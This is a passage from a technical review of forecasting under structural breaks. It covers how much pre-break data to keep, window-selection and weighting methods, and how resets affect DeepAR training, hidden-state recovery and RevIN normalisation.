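$$\frac{D^2}{V} < \frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n}$$

With 10 readings after the break and 40 before it, the right-hand side is 0.125. Its square root is about 0.35, so all 40 old readings are worth keeping if the shift is smaller than 0.35 noise standard deviations. V(1/m + 1/n) is the variance of the difference between the two regimes' averages, so the old data are worth keeping if the shift is smaller than the standard error of that difference.

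A forecaster can also keep only the most recent part of the old data. If a is the share of the window that comes from before the break, the error becomes a²D² + (1 − a)V/n, which is smallest at

$$a = \frac{V}{2nD^2}$$

This agrees with Pesaran and Timmermann's general formula. If a comes out larger than the available data allow, the best choice is to keep everything. The table gives the errors for n = 10 and m = 40, in units of V.

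| Shift, in noise standard deviations | Keep all 40 | Keep none | Best number to keep | Error with that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 40 | 0.020 |
| 0.2 | 0.046 | 0.100 | 40 | 0.046 |
| 0.35 | 0.098 | 0.100 | 7 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.180 | 0.100 | 3 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.660 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 2.580 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |

The next reading is also noisy, so the squared forecast error is V plus the figure in the table. For a shift of 0.35, the best window gives 1.08V and both extremes give about 1.10V, so choosing the best window reduces the error by only 2%. For a shift of 2, ignoring the break gives an error of 3.58V instead of 1.10V. If most breaks in Stock and Watson's series were small or old, modelling them would have gained little on average, even though ignoring a large recent break greatly increases the error.

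The table also shows that keeping too much old data adds more and more error as the shift grows, while discarding too much never adds more than V/n. Once there are about ten readings from the new regime, someone who has no idea how large the shift was should therefore lean towards discarding.

Pick and Tom Boot developed a test of whether a break is large enough for modelling it to improve the forecast. A break early in the sample has to be about three standard deviations of the forecast model's distribution, while a later break can be smaller but still has to exceed one. They ran the test on 130 US series in rolling ten-year windows, and it found far fewer breaks than Andrews's test did.

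Pesaran and Timmermann show that in regression, old data are more useful if they are less noisy than new data. If the level has not changed, the first few old readings help only if their noise variance is less than twice the current one. The best share of old data also rises roughly in proportion to the number of coefficients, since more data are needed to estimate more coefficients. This suggests that a neural network with thousands of parameters benefits more from old data than an average does, but the proofs cover only linear regression. They also assume that the predictors are unrelated to past and future noise, which rules out models that use the series' own past values.

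### Choosing a window without knowing the break

The formula for the best share needs the date of the break, its size and the noise variance. When a forecast is due soon after a break, all of these are poorly known. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore compared several practical rules:

- Estimate the break date with Bai and Perron's method and use only the data after it.
- Estimate the date and the size of the break, and put them into the formula for the best share.
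- Try many starting points for the data, and keep the one that would have forecast the last quarter of the sample best. This is cross-validation.
- Make a forecast from every starting point and average them, with equal weights or with more weight on windows that have forecast well recently.

The simulation used 5,000 samples in which the next value of y depends on the current values of y and of a second series, x. The table shows the mean squared forecast error for samples of 100 observations with a break after the 75th, relative to that of a model that uses the whole sample.

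| What changes | Data after the estimated break | Estimated best share | Cross-validated start | Equal average over starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.017 | 1.017 | 1.032 | 1.030 |
| Effect of y's own past falls from 0.9 to 0.7 | 0.649 | 0.686 | 0.815 | 0.732 |
| Effect of x rises from 1 to 1.5 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.828 | 0.791 |
| Effect of x rises from 1 to 2 | 0.400 | 0.429 | 0.559 | 0.563 |
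| Noise standard deviation rises from 1 to 4 | 1.207 | 1.191 | 1.030 | 1.038 |

Using only post-break data works best when the break is large and therefore easy to date, while averaging over starting points works better for small breaks, which are hard to date. The estimated best share did worse than the plain post-break window in all three rows where a coefficient changed, because errors in the estimated size and date of the break outweighed the theoretical gain. Even with the true date, it did worse in the second row (0.592 versus 0.568).

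Cross-validation did badly on these late breaks because every window it considered included at least ten observations from before the break. It reserved the last 25 observations for scoring and required at least 10 before them, so the latest start it could pick was observation 65. When the break came after observation 25 or 50, cross-validation was often among the best methods. Pesaran and Timmermann concluded that estimating the break date and then cross-validating is generally the more robust approach, but in their own results the post-break window or the equal average did better when the break was very recent.

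They also simulated series with two breaks, including one where the effect of y's own past goes from 0.9 to 0.7 and back to 0.9. In that case, the oldest third of the data is a better guide to the future than the middle third, but a window that runs back from the present can't include the oldest third without the middle. The shredder's resets pose a similar problem.

### Watching for breaks or always favouring recent data

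Some methods give old data less weight without trying to detect a break. A rolling window of fixed length gives equal weight to the last M readings and none to the rest. Exponential weighting multiplies the weight by 1 − λ for each step into the past. The resulting average is about as noisy as a plain average of 39 readings when λ = 0.05 and of six when λ = 0.3. Averaging forecasts over many windows also favours recent data, because the newest reading is in every window and the oldest is in only one. For the mean of 100 readings, averaging over all 100 possible windows gives the newest reading a weight of 5.2%, the fiftieth newest 0.7% and the oldest 0.01%.

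Eklund and colleagues compared these methods with monitoring, which tests for a break at every step and reacts to an alarm. Their scheme runs a CUSUM on a model's forecast errors, with a threshold adjusted for repeated testing. After an alarm, the forecaster waits five readings and then mixes two forecasts, one from the full history and one from the data since the alarm. The weight shifts steadily from the first forecast to the second over 20 or 60 readings.

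In the simulations, the break came at observation 110 and the forecasts ran from observation 100 to 150. The real data were 94 UK and 97 US quarterly economic series. The table shows root mean squared errors relative to an autoregressive model that uses the full history, averaged over the series for the real data.

| Method | Simulated, no break | Simulated, mean rises by 0.4 | Simulated, mean rises by 1.2 | UK, 2000–2008 | US, 1975–1986 |
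|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, 60-reading hand-over | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.980 | 1.005 |
| Rolling window of 60 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.959 | 1.012 |
| Average over all windows | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.903 | 1.032 |
| Exponential weights, λ = 0.05 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.914 | 1.043 |
| Exponential weights, average of λ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.80 | 1.029 | 1.221 |

Monitoring gained little even when the break was large, partly because weight shifted slowly to the post-break model. Even with an instant alarm, that model would have had only about 60% of the weight by the last simulated forecast. Shifting the weight over 20 readings lowered the error to 0.95 for the larger jump, but a 20-reading rolling window lowered it to 0.75. Eklund and colleagues chose the shift periods arbitrarily, so a faster scheme might have done better, though the delay before the alarm would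 remain.

However, monitoring rarely did harm. On each method's worst UK series of 2000–2008, the error exceeded the full-history model's by 2.5% for monitoring, 30% for averaging over windows and 62% for the fast exponential weights. Eklund and colleagues judged averaging the best compromise, partly because it has no window length or decay rate to choose.

The benefit also depended on how many breaks there were. A Bai and Perron test found breaks in 33 of the 94 UK series but in only 6 of the 97 US ones, and in the earliest US period no method beat the full history on average. In simulations, the mean shifted by a random amount of at most one noise standard deviation. When shifts came every 10 readings on average, the fast exponential weights cut the error to 0.38 of the full-history figure, the best of any method. When they came every 100 readings, the slower weights beat the fast ones,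 0.85 to 0.91. A good decay rate for one series can therefore be poor for another.

### Differencing and intercept correction

Eklund and colleagues left out the methods Hendry often recommended, which accept some bias or noise to recover quickly from a break. The simplest is the random-walk forecast, which repeats the last value. After one observation from the new regime, the size of the shift no longer affects the forecast. Neural forecasters that subtract the last value of each input window use the same idea.

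The drawback is that the forecast includes the last reading's noise. If readings are independent, the squared error is 2V, against about V for a well-estimated mean. If each deviation from the mean is 0.8 times the previous one plus noise, repeating the last value gives a squared error only 11% higher than the correct model's. Repeating the last value therefore adds little error for persistent series, which are common in economics.

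Double differencing forecasts the last value plus the last change, so it can follow a change in trend as well as a change in level. In the toy filter series, the reading falls from 32 to 20 when the filter is replaced. Double differencing treats the fall as a trend and forecasts 8 for the next hour, when the reading is 22. After that its forecasts are exactly right, because the reading climbs by 2 every hour, while the random walk's forecasts are always 2 too low. Double differencing would suit a filter that rarely needs replacing, as long as someone suppresses the forecast just after each replacement.

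Intercept correction keeps the original model and adds its recent average error to the next forecast. In the example with φ = 0.8, a shift of D makes the one-step forecast too low by D at the jump and by 0.2D at every later step. Averaging the last r errors, all from after the jump, removes the bias but multiplies the noise variance by 1 + 1/r. With four such errors, the correction is worthwhile if the shift exceeds 2.5 noise standard deviations. If the only available error is the one at the jump, the correction adds D where 0.2D is needed, and the forecast overshoots.

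### Learned and tested windows, 2024 to 2026

Later researchers have tried to automate the choice of window. In *Optimal starting point for time series forecasting*, Zhong, Ren and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict where the history used to forecast each series should start. They divided each training series into five intervals, made forecasts using data from four starting points in each, and labelled the series with the interval that gave the lowest average error. A model built from decision trees then learned to predict that interval from features of the series such as its curvature and autocorrelation. For a new series, the method averages the forecasts made from four starting points in the predicted interval.

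They tested it on yearly, quarterly and monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition. With exponential smoothing as the forecaster, the best version lowered the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) by 21%, from 1.61 to 1.27, but the mean absolute percentage error by only 4%, from 15.96 to 15.29. For daily series, MASE fell from 3.28 to 2.71, while the percentage error rose slightly, from 4.81 to 4.90.

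The gap may come from the scaling, because the paper's formula does not specify whether the naive error in the MASE is computed on the full series or the shortened one. If it is the shortened one, cutting a calm early period would lower the MASE without improving the forecasts. The percentage errors are safer evidence, and they point to a small gain. On exchange rates, where simply forecasting the last value is hard to beat, the learned start did worse than the full series with several of the forecasting models.

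*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* uses the longest window of recent data that passes a test against every shorter one. The test compares the errors of the two windows' estimates on the shorter window's data, and the longer window fails if its error is higher by more than a threshold. To set the threshold, the procedure repeatedly draws random samples from the shorter window, re-estimates on each one, and takes the 90th percentile of the extra error relative to the original short-window estimate.

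In the earlier example with 250 observations on each side of a shift in the mean, the threshold is about 0.011V. The extra error is about D²/4, so the procedure would typically reject the long window once the shift exceeds 0.21 noise standard deviations. Under the formula for keeping all the data, the limit is 0.09. For shifts between 0.09 and 0.21, the procedure keeps old data that it should drop, but even at a shift of 0.2 this adds less than 1% to the squared error of the next forecast.

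The paper tested the procedure on value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. In simulations of 2,000 observations with one jump of two noise standard deviations, the procedure's mean squared error was 0.019, compared with 0.028 for a fixed window of 250 observations and 0.125 for the full history. When the mean drifted randomly instead of jumping, the fixed window did as well or slightly better. On the S&P 500 stock index from the end of 2006 to October 2025, the paper used a forecast loss that scores value at risk jointly with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. The procedure's average forecast loss was 4% below that of the 250-day window and 7% below that of the full history. An earlier method with a fixed formula for the threshold did better in the 2008 crisis and the COVID-19 crash, so the new threshold is not clearly better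 when breaks matter most.

Some forecasters summarise a large set of variables in a few common factors and use those as predictors. Both the factors and the coefficients have to be estimated, so the choice of window affects both. Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, first makes a preliminary forecast from a much longer window, using a regression whose coefficients change linearly over time. The method then picks the window whose ordinary forecast is closest to the preliminary one. Noise in the coefficients shrinks like 1/√R, where R is the window length, and the error from drift grows like R/T, where T is the length of the record. Leaving aside the error in the factors, the two balance when R is proportional to T^(2/3), so a record eight times as long needs a window four times as long. Djogbenou reports substantially lower squared error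 in simulations. The theory assumes that coefficients change smoothly, so it does not cover an abrupt change such as a filter replacement.

In *Which Past Matters?*, Chalvatzis (2026) studied the same question for neural networks. Chalvatzis trained a small transformer, a network that learns how strongly to combine each input with the others, to forecast the returns of up to 1,000 US stocks over the next 5 to 120 minutes. The training data covered 6, 12 or 24 months, chosen in four ways: the latest consecutive months, a random selection, a random selection that favoured recent months, and the same recency-weighted selection with more validation periods. Retraining all twelve configurations every month from January 2025 to October 2026 took 264 training runs.

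The score was the rank correlation between forecast and actual returns after removing common market factors. At the 5-minute horizon, a selection of six months that favoured recent data scored highest, with a correlation of 0.0190, against 0.0135 for the latest six consecutive months, so including some older months was more useful than using only the most recent ones. At 60 and 120 minutes, random selections of 24 and 12 months scored highest. Among the consecutive blocks, 24 months was not the best length at any horizon.

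Most of these differences are uncertain. The 95% interval for the advantage at 5 minutes runs from slightly below zero to 0.012, and only one of the five comparisons that Chalvatzis reports has an interval entirely above zero. The experiment trained the network from a single random starting point, and the pool of eligible months grew with the amount of training data, so the effects of quantity and age are hard to separate. Performance also varied far more over time than between configurations. At 5 minutes, the average of all twelve models' forecasts had a correlation of 0.037 in the first half of 2025 and 0.003 in the second.

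That average beat each individual configuration at 15, 20 and 25 minutes and ranked in the top three at all other horizons. A forecaster in January 2025 could not have known which configuration would be best, but could have averaged them all. In the simulations of Pesaran and Timmermann and of Eklund and colleagues, averaging over histories also did well when breaks were small, but often did worse than other methods when they were large.

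## Recurrent probabilistic forecasters and windows that cross a break, 2017 to 2020

Averaging forecasts over many histories takes little time when each model fits quickly. A large neural forecaster can take hours to train, so its users normally fit one network to windows from the whole record, including any breaks. *DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017), a well-known example from Amazon published in a journal in 2020, describes a recurrent network that outputs a full distribution for each future value. A break can harm DeepAR while it trains, while it reads its input window and while it forecasts.

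### How DeepAR makes a forecast

Amazon had to forecast weekly sales for about 500,000 products, many of them new. DeepAR trains one network on all the series, so a product with a short history benefits from what the network has learned about similar products.

Salinas and colleagues trained their network on windows with different starting points from each series. For the hourly electricity use of 370 customers, they used 500,000 windows, each with 168 hours of input and a 24-hour forecast horizon. A window may begin before its series does, with zeros filling the gap, so the network also learns to forecast new products. The network also receives the hour of the day, the day of the week and the age of the series as inputs. The procedure does not check whether a window contains a break.

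Sales volumes differ by several orders of magnitude between products, so DeepAR divides the values in each window by a scale:

$$\nu = 1 + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} z_t$$

Here L is the length of the input window. If the readings average 20, ν is 21 and the network receives numbers near 0.95. Very few products sell in large quantities, so training also draws windows with probability proportional to ν. Otherwise training would rarely include the biggest sellers.

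The network reads the scaled values one at a time through LSTM (long short-term memory) cells. Each cell keeps a memory c_t and a hidden state h_t:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol ⊙ denotes element-by-element multiplication, and c̃_t is the new material that could enter the memory. The cell computes the gates f_t, i_t and o_t, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, from the current input and the previous hidden state. The forget gate f_t sets how much old memory stays, the input gate i_t sets how much new material enters, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the memory reaches the hidden state.

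Two formulas turn the hidden state into a normal distribution for the next value:

$$\mu_t = \nu\,(w_\mu^\top h_t + b_\mu), \qquad \sigma_t = \nu \log\!\big(1 + e^{\,w_\sigma^\top h_t + b_\sigma}\big)$$

The network learns the weights w and b, and the second formula keeps the standard deviation positive. For counts such as sales, DeepAR uses a negative binomial distribution instead of a normal one. Training adjusts all the weights to maximise the total log density of the true values over every step of every window. During training, the network receives the true previous value at each step, even inside the horizon.

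When DeepAR forecasts, the true future values aren't available as inputs, so it uses its own samples. It reads the input window, computes μ and σ for the first future step, and draws a random number from the distribution they define. It uses that number as if it were an observation to compute μ and σ for the second step, draws again, and continues to the end of the horizon, which produces one possible path. Salinas and colleagues drew 200 paths per forecast and computed the quantiles from them.

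On the electricity series, the method's total absolute error was 7% of total consumption, compared with 16% for an earlier method based on matrix factorisation. But the reported accuracy figures pool all the series and dates, so a reader can't tell how accurate the method is near a break.

### Resets in the training windows

Take an hourly series in which the next reading would ordinarily be m plus noise with standard deviation s. At each hour there is also a chance p that a technician resets the machine, which lowers the reading by D. If the network can't foresee the reset, the same inputs lead to an ordinary reading in a share 1 − p of the training cases and to a reset in the rest. The normal distribution with the highest likelihood is the one that matches the mean and variance of all the cases:

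$$\mu = m - pD, \qquad \sigma^2 = s^2 + p(1-p)D^2$$

The mean falls by pD because a share p of the cases lies D lower. The extra variance is p(1 − p)D², because whether a reset happens is a yes-or-no variable with variance p(1 − p), and multiplying it by D multiplies its variance by D².

With p = 0.01, D = 100 and s = 2, the forecast mean is 1 too low in every ordinary hour, a milder form of the phantom drop that Jungbluth and Lederer warn about. The error in the spread is much larger. The variance rises from 4 to 103, so the standard deviation is 10.1 and the forecast interval is about five times too wide. A 90% interval should reach 3.3 above and below m, but this one runs from 17.7 below to 15.7 above. It contains practically every ordinary reading and no reset, so its coverage is 99%.

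Half of the extra width lies above the mean, although resets only lower the reading. The shredder's operators want early warning of high pollution readings, and a model like this would forecast m + 15 as a plausible reading for the next hour, although the noise alone would almost never produce one.

The ratio of the fitted standard deviation to the true noise depends on p and on the size of the reset relative to the noise:

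| Chance of a reset per step | Reset of 10 noise standard deviations | Reset of 25 | Reset of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.05 | 1.27 | 1.87 |
| 0.01 | 1.41 | 2.68 | 5.07 |
| 0.05 | 2.40 | 5.54 | 10.94 |

Rare resets do little harm unless they are very large. The shredder had nine replacements in 10,200 hours, so the probability p of a reset in any hour is about 0.0009. At that rate, a drop would have to be about 34 times the standard deviation of the noise to double the variance.

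More data or longer training would not help, because no other normal distribution scores better than the wide one. On the log score, where lower is better, the wide distribution averages 3.74 in the example. A normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the ordinary readings averages 14.6, because it scores 1,252 at each reset. A mixture of two normal distributions, one for ordinary readings and one for resets, would average 2.17. Salinas and colleagues mention mixtures as an option for complicated distributions, so the problem comes from choosing a normal distribution, not from the recurrent network.

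The derivation also assumes that a reset is equally likely in every hour. In a filter series, the reading helps somewhat to predict a reset, because technicians replace clogged filters. Suppose that all resets happen in the tenth of the hours with the highest readings, where the chance of a reset is 0.1. A flexible network can learn this, and its forecasts are then accurate in the other nine tenths of the hours. In the high hours, though, the mean is 10 too low and the standard deviation is 30, or 15 times the noise. Uncertainty is justified there, but a symmetrical distribution again puts much of it on the wrong side, just when the operator most needs to know whether the reading will climb further.

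DeepAR's sampling rule could make this worse. It draws windows with probability proportional to their scale, which makes sense across products of different sizes. Within one filter series, however, large-scale windows have high readings, which tend to come just before a replacement. A window with an average reading of 110 has a scale of 111 and is drawn 3.6 times as often as one with an average of 30. Resets would therefore be more frequent in the training data than in the actual series.

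During training, the network receives the true previous value at each step, so a reset spoils only one forecast in a window. The next forecast starts from the low reading. A network that outputs all 24 hours at once does not get this correction. The chance that a reset has occurred by the 24th hour is 21%. If any reset leaves the reading 100 lower, the best mean for that hour is 21 too low and the fitted standard deviation is 41.

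### A break inside the input window

After a reset, a forecaster should base its predictions on the new readings, but DeepAR's scale and hidden state still depend on the old ones.

Suppose the readings fall from about 120 to about 20, and the network reads the last 168 hours. The scale is 1 plus the average of all 168 readings, so it moves to the new level only as the old readings leave the window. The last column shows the error in the forecast mean, in the units of the data, if the network's scaled output is off by 0.05.

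| Hours since the reset | Scale ν | Current reading after scaling | Effect of an output error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120.4 | 0.17 | 6.0 |
| 24 | 106.7 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 84 | 71.0 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 144 | 35.3 | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| 168 | 21.0 | 0.95 | 1.1 |

A day after the reset, the same small error in the network's output produces a forecast error five times as large as it will a week later. The network also has to output a standard deviation of 0.019 to match noise of 2, where it would normally output 0.095. It could learn to do this because the drop is easy to see in the scaled values, where old readings appear as about 1.12 and new ones as about 0.19. But it needs enough examples. With inputs of 168 hours, about 15% of the shredder's hours would have a scale calculated from readings on both sides of a reset, and these hours all come from just nine resets. Later window normalisation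 methods try to remove such differences in level.

The hidden state adds a second trace of the old regime, and the forget gate determines how long it lasts. Salinas and colleagues set the gate's bias to 1, which starts the gate at roughly 0.73. If it stayed there, the memory of a reading would halve in about two steps. But training moves the gates, and a network that has to remember a weekly pattern needs some of them close to 1. At 0.99, the memory takes 69 steps to halve. DeepAR starts each input window with an empty state, so the trace is gone once the break has left the window.

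Chang (2026), in *Backward Coherence and Hidden-State Stability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, derived a bound on the time a hidden state needs to recover. The main assumption is contraction. If two copies of the network start from different states and receive the same inputs, the distance between their states must shrink at every step by at least a fixed factor ρ, which is below 1. To see why this leads to recovery, let one copy come out of the old regime and let the other have always been in the new one. As they receive the same new readings, the first copy converges on the second. The bound for the state k steps after the break is

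$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_{k} - m_{\text{new}} \rVert \;\le\; \rho^{\,k}(\Delta + \delta) + S$$

Here m_new is the average hidden state in the new regime and Δ is its distance from the average state in the old one. δ measures how far the state still was from the old average when the break came. S is the ordinary spread of states around m_new, which remains however long the regime lasts. If the old regime was long enough for δ to be negligible, the trace of it shrinks to the size of the ordinary spread after about

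$$\tau \approx \frac{\log(\Delta / S)}{1 - \rho}$$

steps. For a break that moves the average state by 20 times the ordinary spread, τ is about 30 steps if ρ is 0.9, 300 if it is 0.99 and 1,500 if it is 0.998. The shredder's shortest regime lasted 380 hours, so a network with ρ = 0.99 could spend most of it recovering.

These times are upper limits, and the real ones can be much shorter. Chang measured how quickly Elman networks, which are simple recurrent networks without gates, forget their starting state. Chang gave two copies of a network different starting states and the same inputs, then counted the steps until the gap between their states fell to 2% of its value at the first step. With ρ = 0.9 the bound allows nearly 40 steps, but the gap took only 7 to fall that far. It closed faster because the tanh function flattens out for large values, which shrinks the gap by more than ρ alone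 would.

A second experiment used recordings from motion sensors, in which people switch between activities such as walking and sitting. At the first reading of the new activity, the distance between the hidden state and its new average fell from about 4 to about 2. It then declined slowly and was still about 1.3 after 128 readings. Chang had limited the size of the recurrent weights so that ρ was at most 0.99, and fitted a decay factor of 0.998 per step to the curve. Under that limit, the trace of the old activity should shrink faster than the fitted curve, so some of the remaining distance is presumably ordinary variation within the new activity.

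The result transfers only partly to DeepAR. For an LSTM, Chang takes the largest forget-gate value as the contraction factor, so the guarantee fails if the gate for any element of the memory reaches 1. Chang writes that this is common in series with slow trends, and a clogging filter produces roughly that kind of series. Even gates below 1 may not be enough, because Chang's factor treats the gates as fixed. An LSTM's gates depend on its previous hidden state, so two copies with different states also have different gates.

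A network can still forecast badly after its hidden state recovers from a break. The bound guarantees only that the state reaches the values it normally takes in the new regime. If the network trained on many similar regimes, as with a filter change, its weights turn that state into a sensible forecast. But if the company installs a new type of pump, the state may settle quickly while the weights still fit the old pump.

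Chang also tried to make hidden states more stable by adding a penalty to the training loss, which is large when a small auxiliary network can't reconstruct each state from the next. On simulated series whose mean shifted twice within 100 steps, the penalised networks needed 28% fewer passes through the training data to stabilise, but their forecast loss was slightly worse, at 0.0165 against 0.0156.

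The penalty seemed to help more on monthly US economic data, where the task was to forecast the next month's growth in industrial production. It cut the squared error from 0.0419 to 0.0111, but a Bayesian vector autoregression, a linear model that economists have long used for such data, had an error of 0.0001. The improvement is weak evidence that the penalty helps with breaks, because the network's error was still about a hundred times the linear model's, so the network may just have fitted these data badly.

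### A break in the forecast horizon

If a reset comes in the tenth hour of a 24-hour forecast, every value from then on is too high by about D, whichever model made the forecast. DeepAR also uses its own samples as inputs for later steps, so an error in the one-step distribution, such as the one that resets cause in training, affects every later step.

Take the earlier example with p = 0.01, D = 100 and s = 2, and let each reading ordinarily equal the last one plus noise. At each step DeepAR draws a change from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 10.1. After 24 steps the changes add up to a normal distribution with mean −24 and standard deviation 49.7. The true distribution has the same mean and standard deviation, but a very different shape:

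| Reading 24 hours ahead, relative to now | True chance | Chance according to the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 higher | 2% | 19% |
| Within 20 of the current reading | 75% | 28% |
| More than 20 lower | 23% | 53% |

In the 79% of cases with no reset, the forecast mean drifts downwards while the real reading does not change, so an error of 1 per step grows to 24. Checking the mean and variance would not reveal the problem, because both are right on average over all the forecasts.

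None of the sampled paths contains a real reset either, because a drop of 100 in one step lies almost ten standard deviations from the mean. About 3% of the sampled steps are drops of 20 or more, which are too large to come from noise of 2 but much smaller than a reset. About half of the 24-step paths therefore contain at least one such drop. The network then has to forecast from a partial drop that never occurred in training, and its forecasts may be poor.

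With a mixture distribution, the same procedure would work well. Most paths would show no reset, and about a fifth would fall by 100 in a single step and continue from there. Because DeepAR feeds each sample back into the model, a path that has fallen stays at its lower level, which separate forecasts for each hour would not ensure. Salinas and colleagues tested this link between steps on Amazon's sales data by shuffling the samples so that successive values no longer came from the same path. The forecast distribution of total sales over nine weeks became less accurate, and its error at the 90th percentile rose by 10%.

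Researchers had already worried about feeding a network's samples back into it, because the network trains on true values but forecasts from its own samples. This mismatch can cause serious errors in language models, but Salinas and colleagues reported no harm from it in forecasting. They also tried scheduled sampling, which replaces some true values with the network's own samples during training, and found no significant gain in accuracy. Their tests on sales, car parts, electricity and road traffic are good evidence that feedback is safe when the one-step distribution is about right, but a series with frequent resets does not meet that condition.

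### Stock prices and a controlled test

An early comparison of networks on series with breaks came from Kaushik, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Performance evaluation of deep neural networks for forecasting time-series*. They used the daily prices of ten Indian stocks, which they described as volatile and full of structural breaks. The networks trained on prices from 2002 to 2016 and forecast the following two years. There were four designs:

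- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain feed-forward network with two layers of 16 units
- a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters along the input
- an LSTM with layers of 256 and 128 units
- a GRU, a recurrent network with two gates per cell where an LSTM has three, and layers of the same sizes

For forecasts one day ahead, Kaushik and colleagues ranked the MLP first, the LSTM second, the CNN third and the GRU last. The MLP also came first when forecasting the next seven days from 30 days of input. They suggested that the data might not contain the long-range dependence that recurrent networks exploit. Short inputs generally worked best for the MLP. On the stock ACC, with prices scaled from 0 to 1, the MLP's squared error rose from 0.00042 with a three-day window to 0.00175 with a 15-day window. There were exceptions, such as HCL Technologies, where a GRU with a 13-day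 window had an error of 0.00017, about a tenth of the MLP's best.

The experiment can't show that recurrent networks cope badly with breaks. The LSTM had about 460,000 weights, while the MLP, with a three-day window, had 353. Each network trained on fewer than 4,000 daily prices per stock, so the ranking may reflect the networks' size more than their design. The ranking also relies on a strict significance level of 0.0001, at which the MLP beat the LSTM on only three of the ten stocks and the CNN on one.

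The evidence linking the errors to breaks is weaker still. Kaushik and colleagues singled out JSW Steel as having a very high number of breaks, and all four networks did poorly on it, but the paper reports no test that locates the breaks or compares errors before and after them. It also doesn't compare the networks with a forecast that repeats the last price. The best ACC result corresponds to a typical error of 2% of the stock's price range over the whole period. Repeating the last price would give about the same error for a stock that typically moves 2% a day and trades near the top of a range that starts close to zero.

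Sprangers and colleagues isolated the effect of a break by generating their simulated monthly series with and without a single shift. Their program draws the random numbers for the shift separately from those for the series, so the two versions are identical until the shift occurs, and any difference in error comes from the shift. The shift raised the MASE of NHITS, a neural network, by 1.39 when the shift was 6 months old but by almost nothing when it was 72 months old. It raised the MASE of AutoETS little in either case. The standard errors across five repetitions were at most 0.04, so these contrasts are not due to chance. NHITS reads 18 months of data, so the recent shift filled only a third of its window, and the other two thirds still showed the old level.

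The small loss from the old shift is surprising given the reset derivation, because 35 of the 91 complete 36-month windows in each series' 126 months of training data include a shift at that date. If the shifts all went the same way, a network that minimised squared error and could not foresee them would have learned to expect part of each shift. Minimising absolute error would have avoided most of this, as in the toy filter series. Shifts in both directions would also have cancelled out on average. Either explanation would make the result a poor guide to DeepAR on a filter series, where every reset goes down and the normal likelihood fits the mean and the variance.

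NHITS is a feed-forward network that outputs the whole horizon at once, so unlike a recurrent network it has no hidden state that needs to recover and feeds no samples back. Its large loss from a recent shift shows what happens when a network's input window contains two regimes, as DeepAR's also does. DeepAR's loss could be larger or smaller, because a forecaster that reads the series step by step can give most weight to the latest readings, but DeepAR's scale and memory can still reflect the old ones.

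The test also scored only point forecasts. According to the reset derivation, the main harm in training is to the width of the intervals, which MASE doesn't measure. Each series had one permanent shift, so the test didn't cover frequent resets, returns to an earlier level or changes in variance.

An experiment with the software could test most of this. The software can add several shifts to each series, and can change the trend or the variance instead of the level. Someone could train DeepAR on two versions of the same series, one with resets in the history and one without, then test both networks on identical windows that contain no reset. If the derivation is right, the two networks would have similar point errors when resets are rare, but the one trained with resets would give much wider intervals. Replacing the normal distribution with a mixture should then remove most of the difference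 in width.

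## Rescaling each window, from 2021

DeepAR divides each window by one number based on the average size of its values. Later forecasters remove both the level and the scale from each input window, then restore them in the forecast. This step is called window normalisation here, and *NoRIN* (2026) describes it as near-universal in modern neural forecasters.

Rescaling each window works well when the whole window sits at an unfamiliar level, but when a break falls inside the window, it uses one mean and one standard deviation for two regimes.

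### Reversible instance normalisation

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*, introduced the most widely used version, RevIN. For an input window x_1, …, x_L, it computes the window's own mean and standard deviation:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}(x_i-\mu)^2}$$

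The network f reads the rescaled window, and RevIN reverses every step on the output:

$$\tilde x = \alpha\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \hat y = \sigma\,\frac{f(\tilde x)-\beta}{\alpha} + \mu$$

Training sets α and β, which are the same for every window.

Without α and β, RevIN turns both 100, 102, 104 and 200, 202, 204 into −1.22, 0, 1.22. If the network outputs 2.45 for the next step, the forecasts are 106 and 206. In general, shifting the input or multiplying it by a positive factor changes the forecast in the same way. A forecaster without RevIN usually rescales all data by one mean and standard deviation from the training set. If it trained on readings near 100, readings near 200 lie outside the range it learned from. With RevIN, a break that changes only the level or scale does no harm once it has left the input window, because windows from the two regimes are alike after rescaling.

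Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, tested each part of the method with PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in short patches. The table gives mean squared errors for customers or sensors and dates absent from training, with 504 hours of input and a 168-hour horizon.

| Dataset | One mean and standard deviation for all data | RevIN | RevIN, with the training loss on rescaled values |
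|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 21.33 | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| Solar power | 3.24 | 1.97 | 1.94 |
| Road traffic | 6.87 | 8.13 | 8.09 |

Removing α and β changed these errors by at most 0.01. Much of the gain on electricity came from removing differences in level between customers. RevIN cut the error on later dates by 61% for customers in the training data and by 95% for new customers. On traffic, RevIN raised the error by 18%. Berthelier and colleagues found that the traffic data differ little between sensors and periods, and that rescaling each window made the training and test inputs less alike.

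*TSGym* (2025) reports a similar split. Normalising the series won all 24 comparisons on the six datasets with the most drift and lost all eight on two datasets with almost no drift.

### A window with two levels

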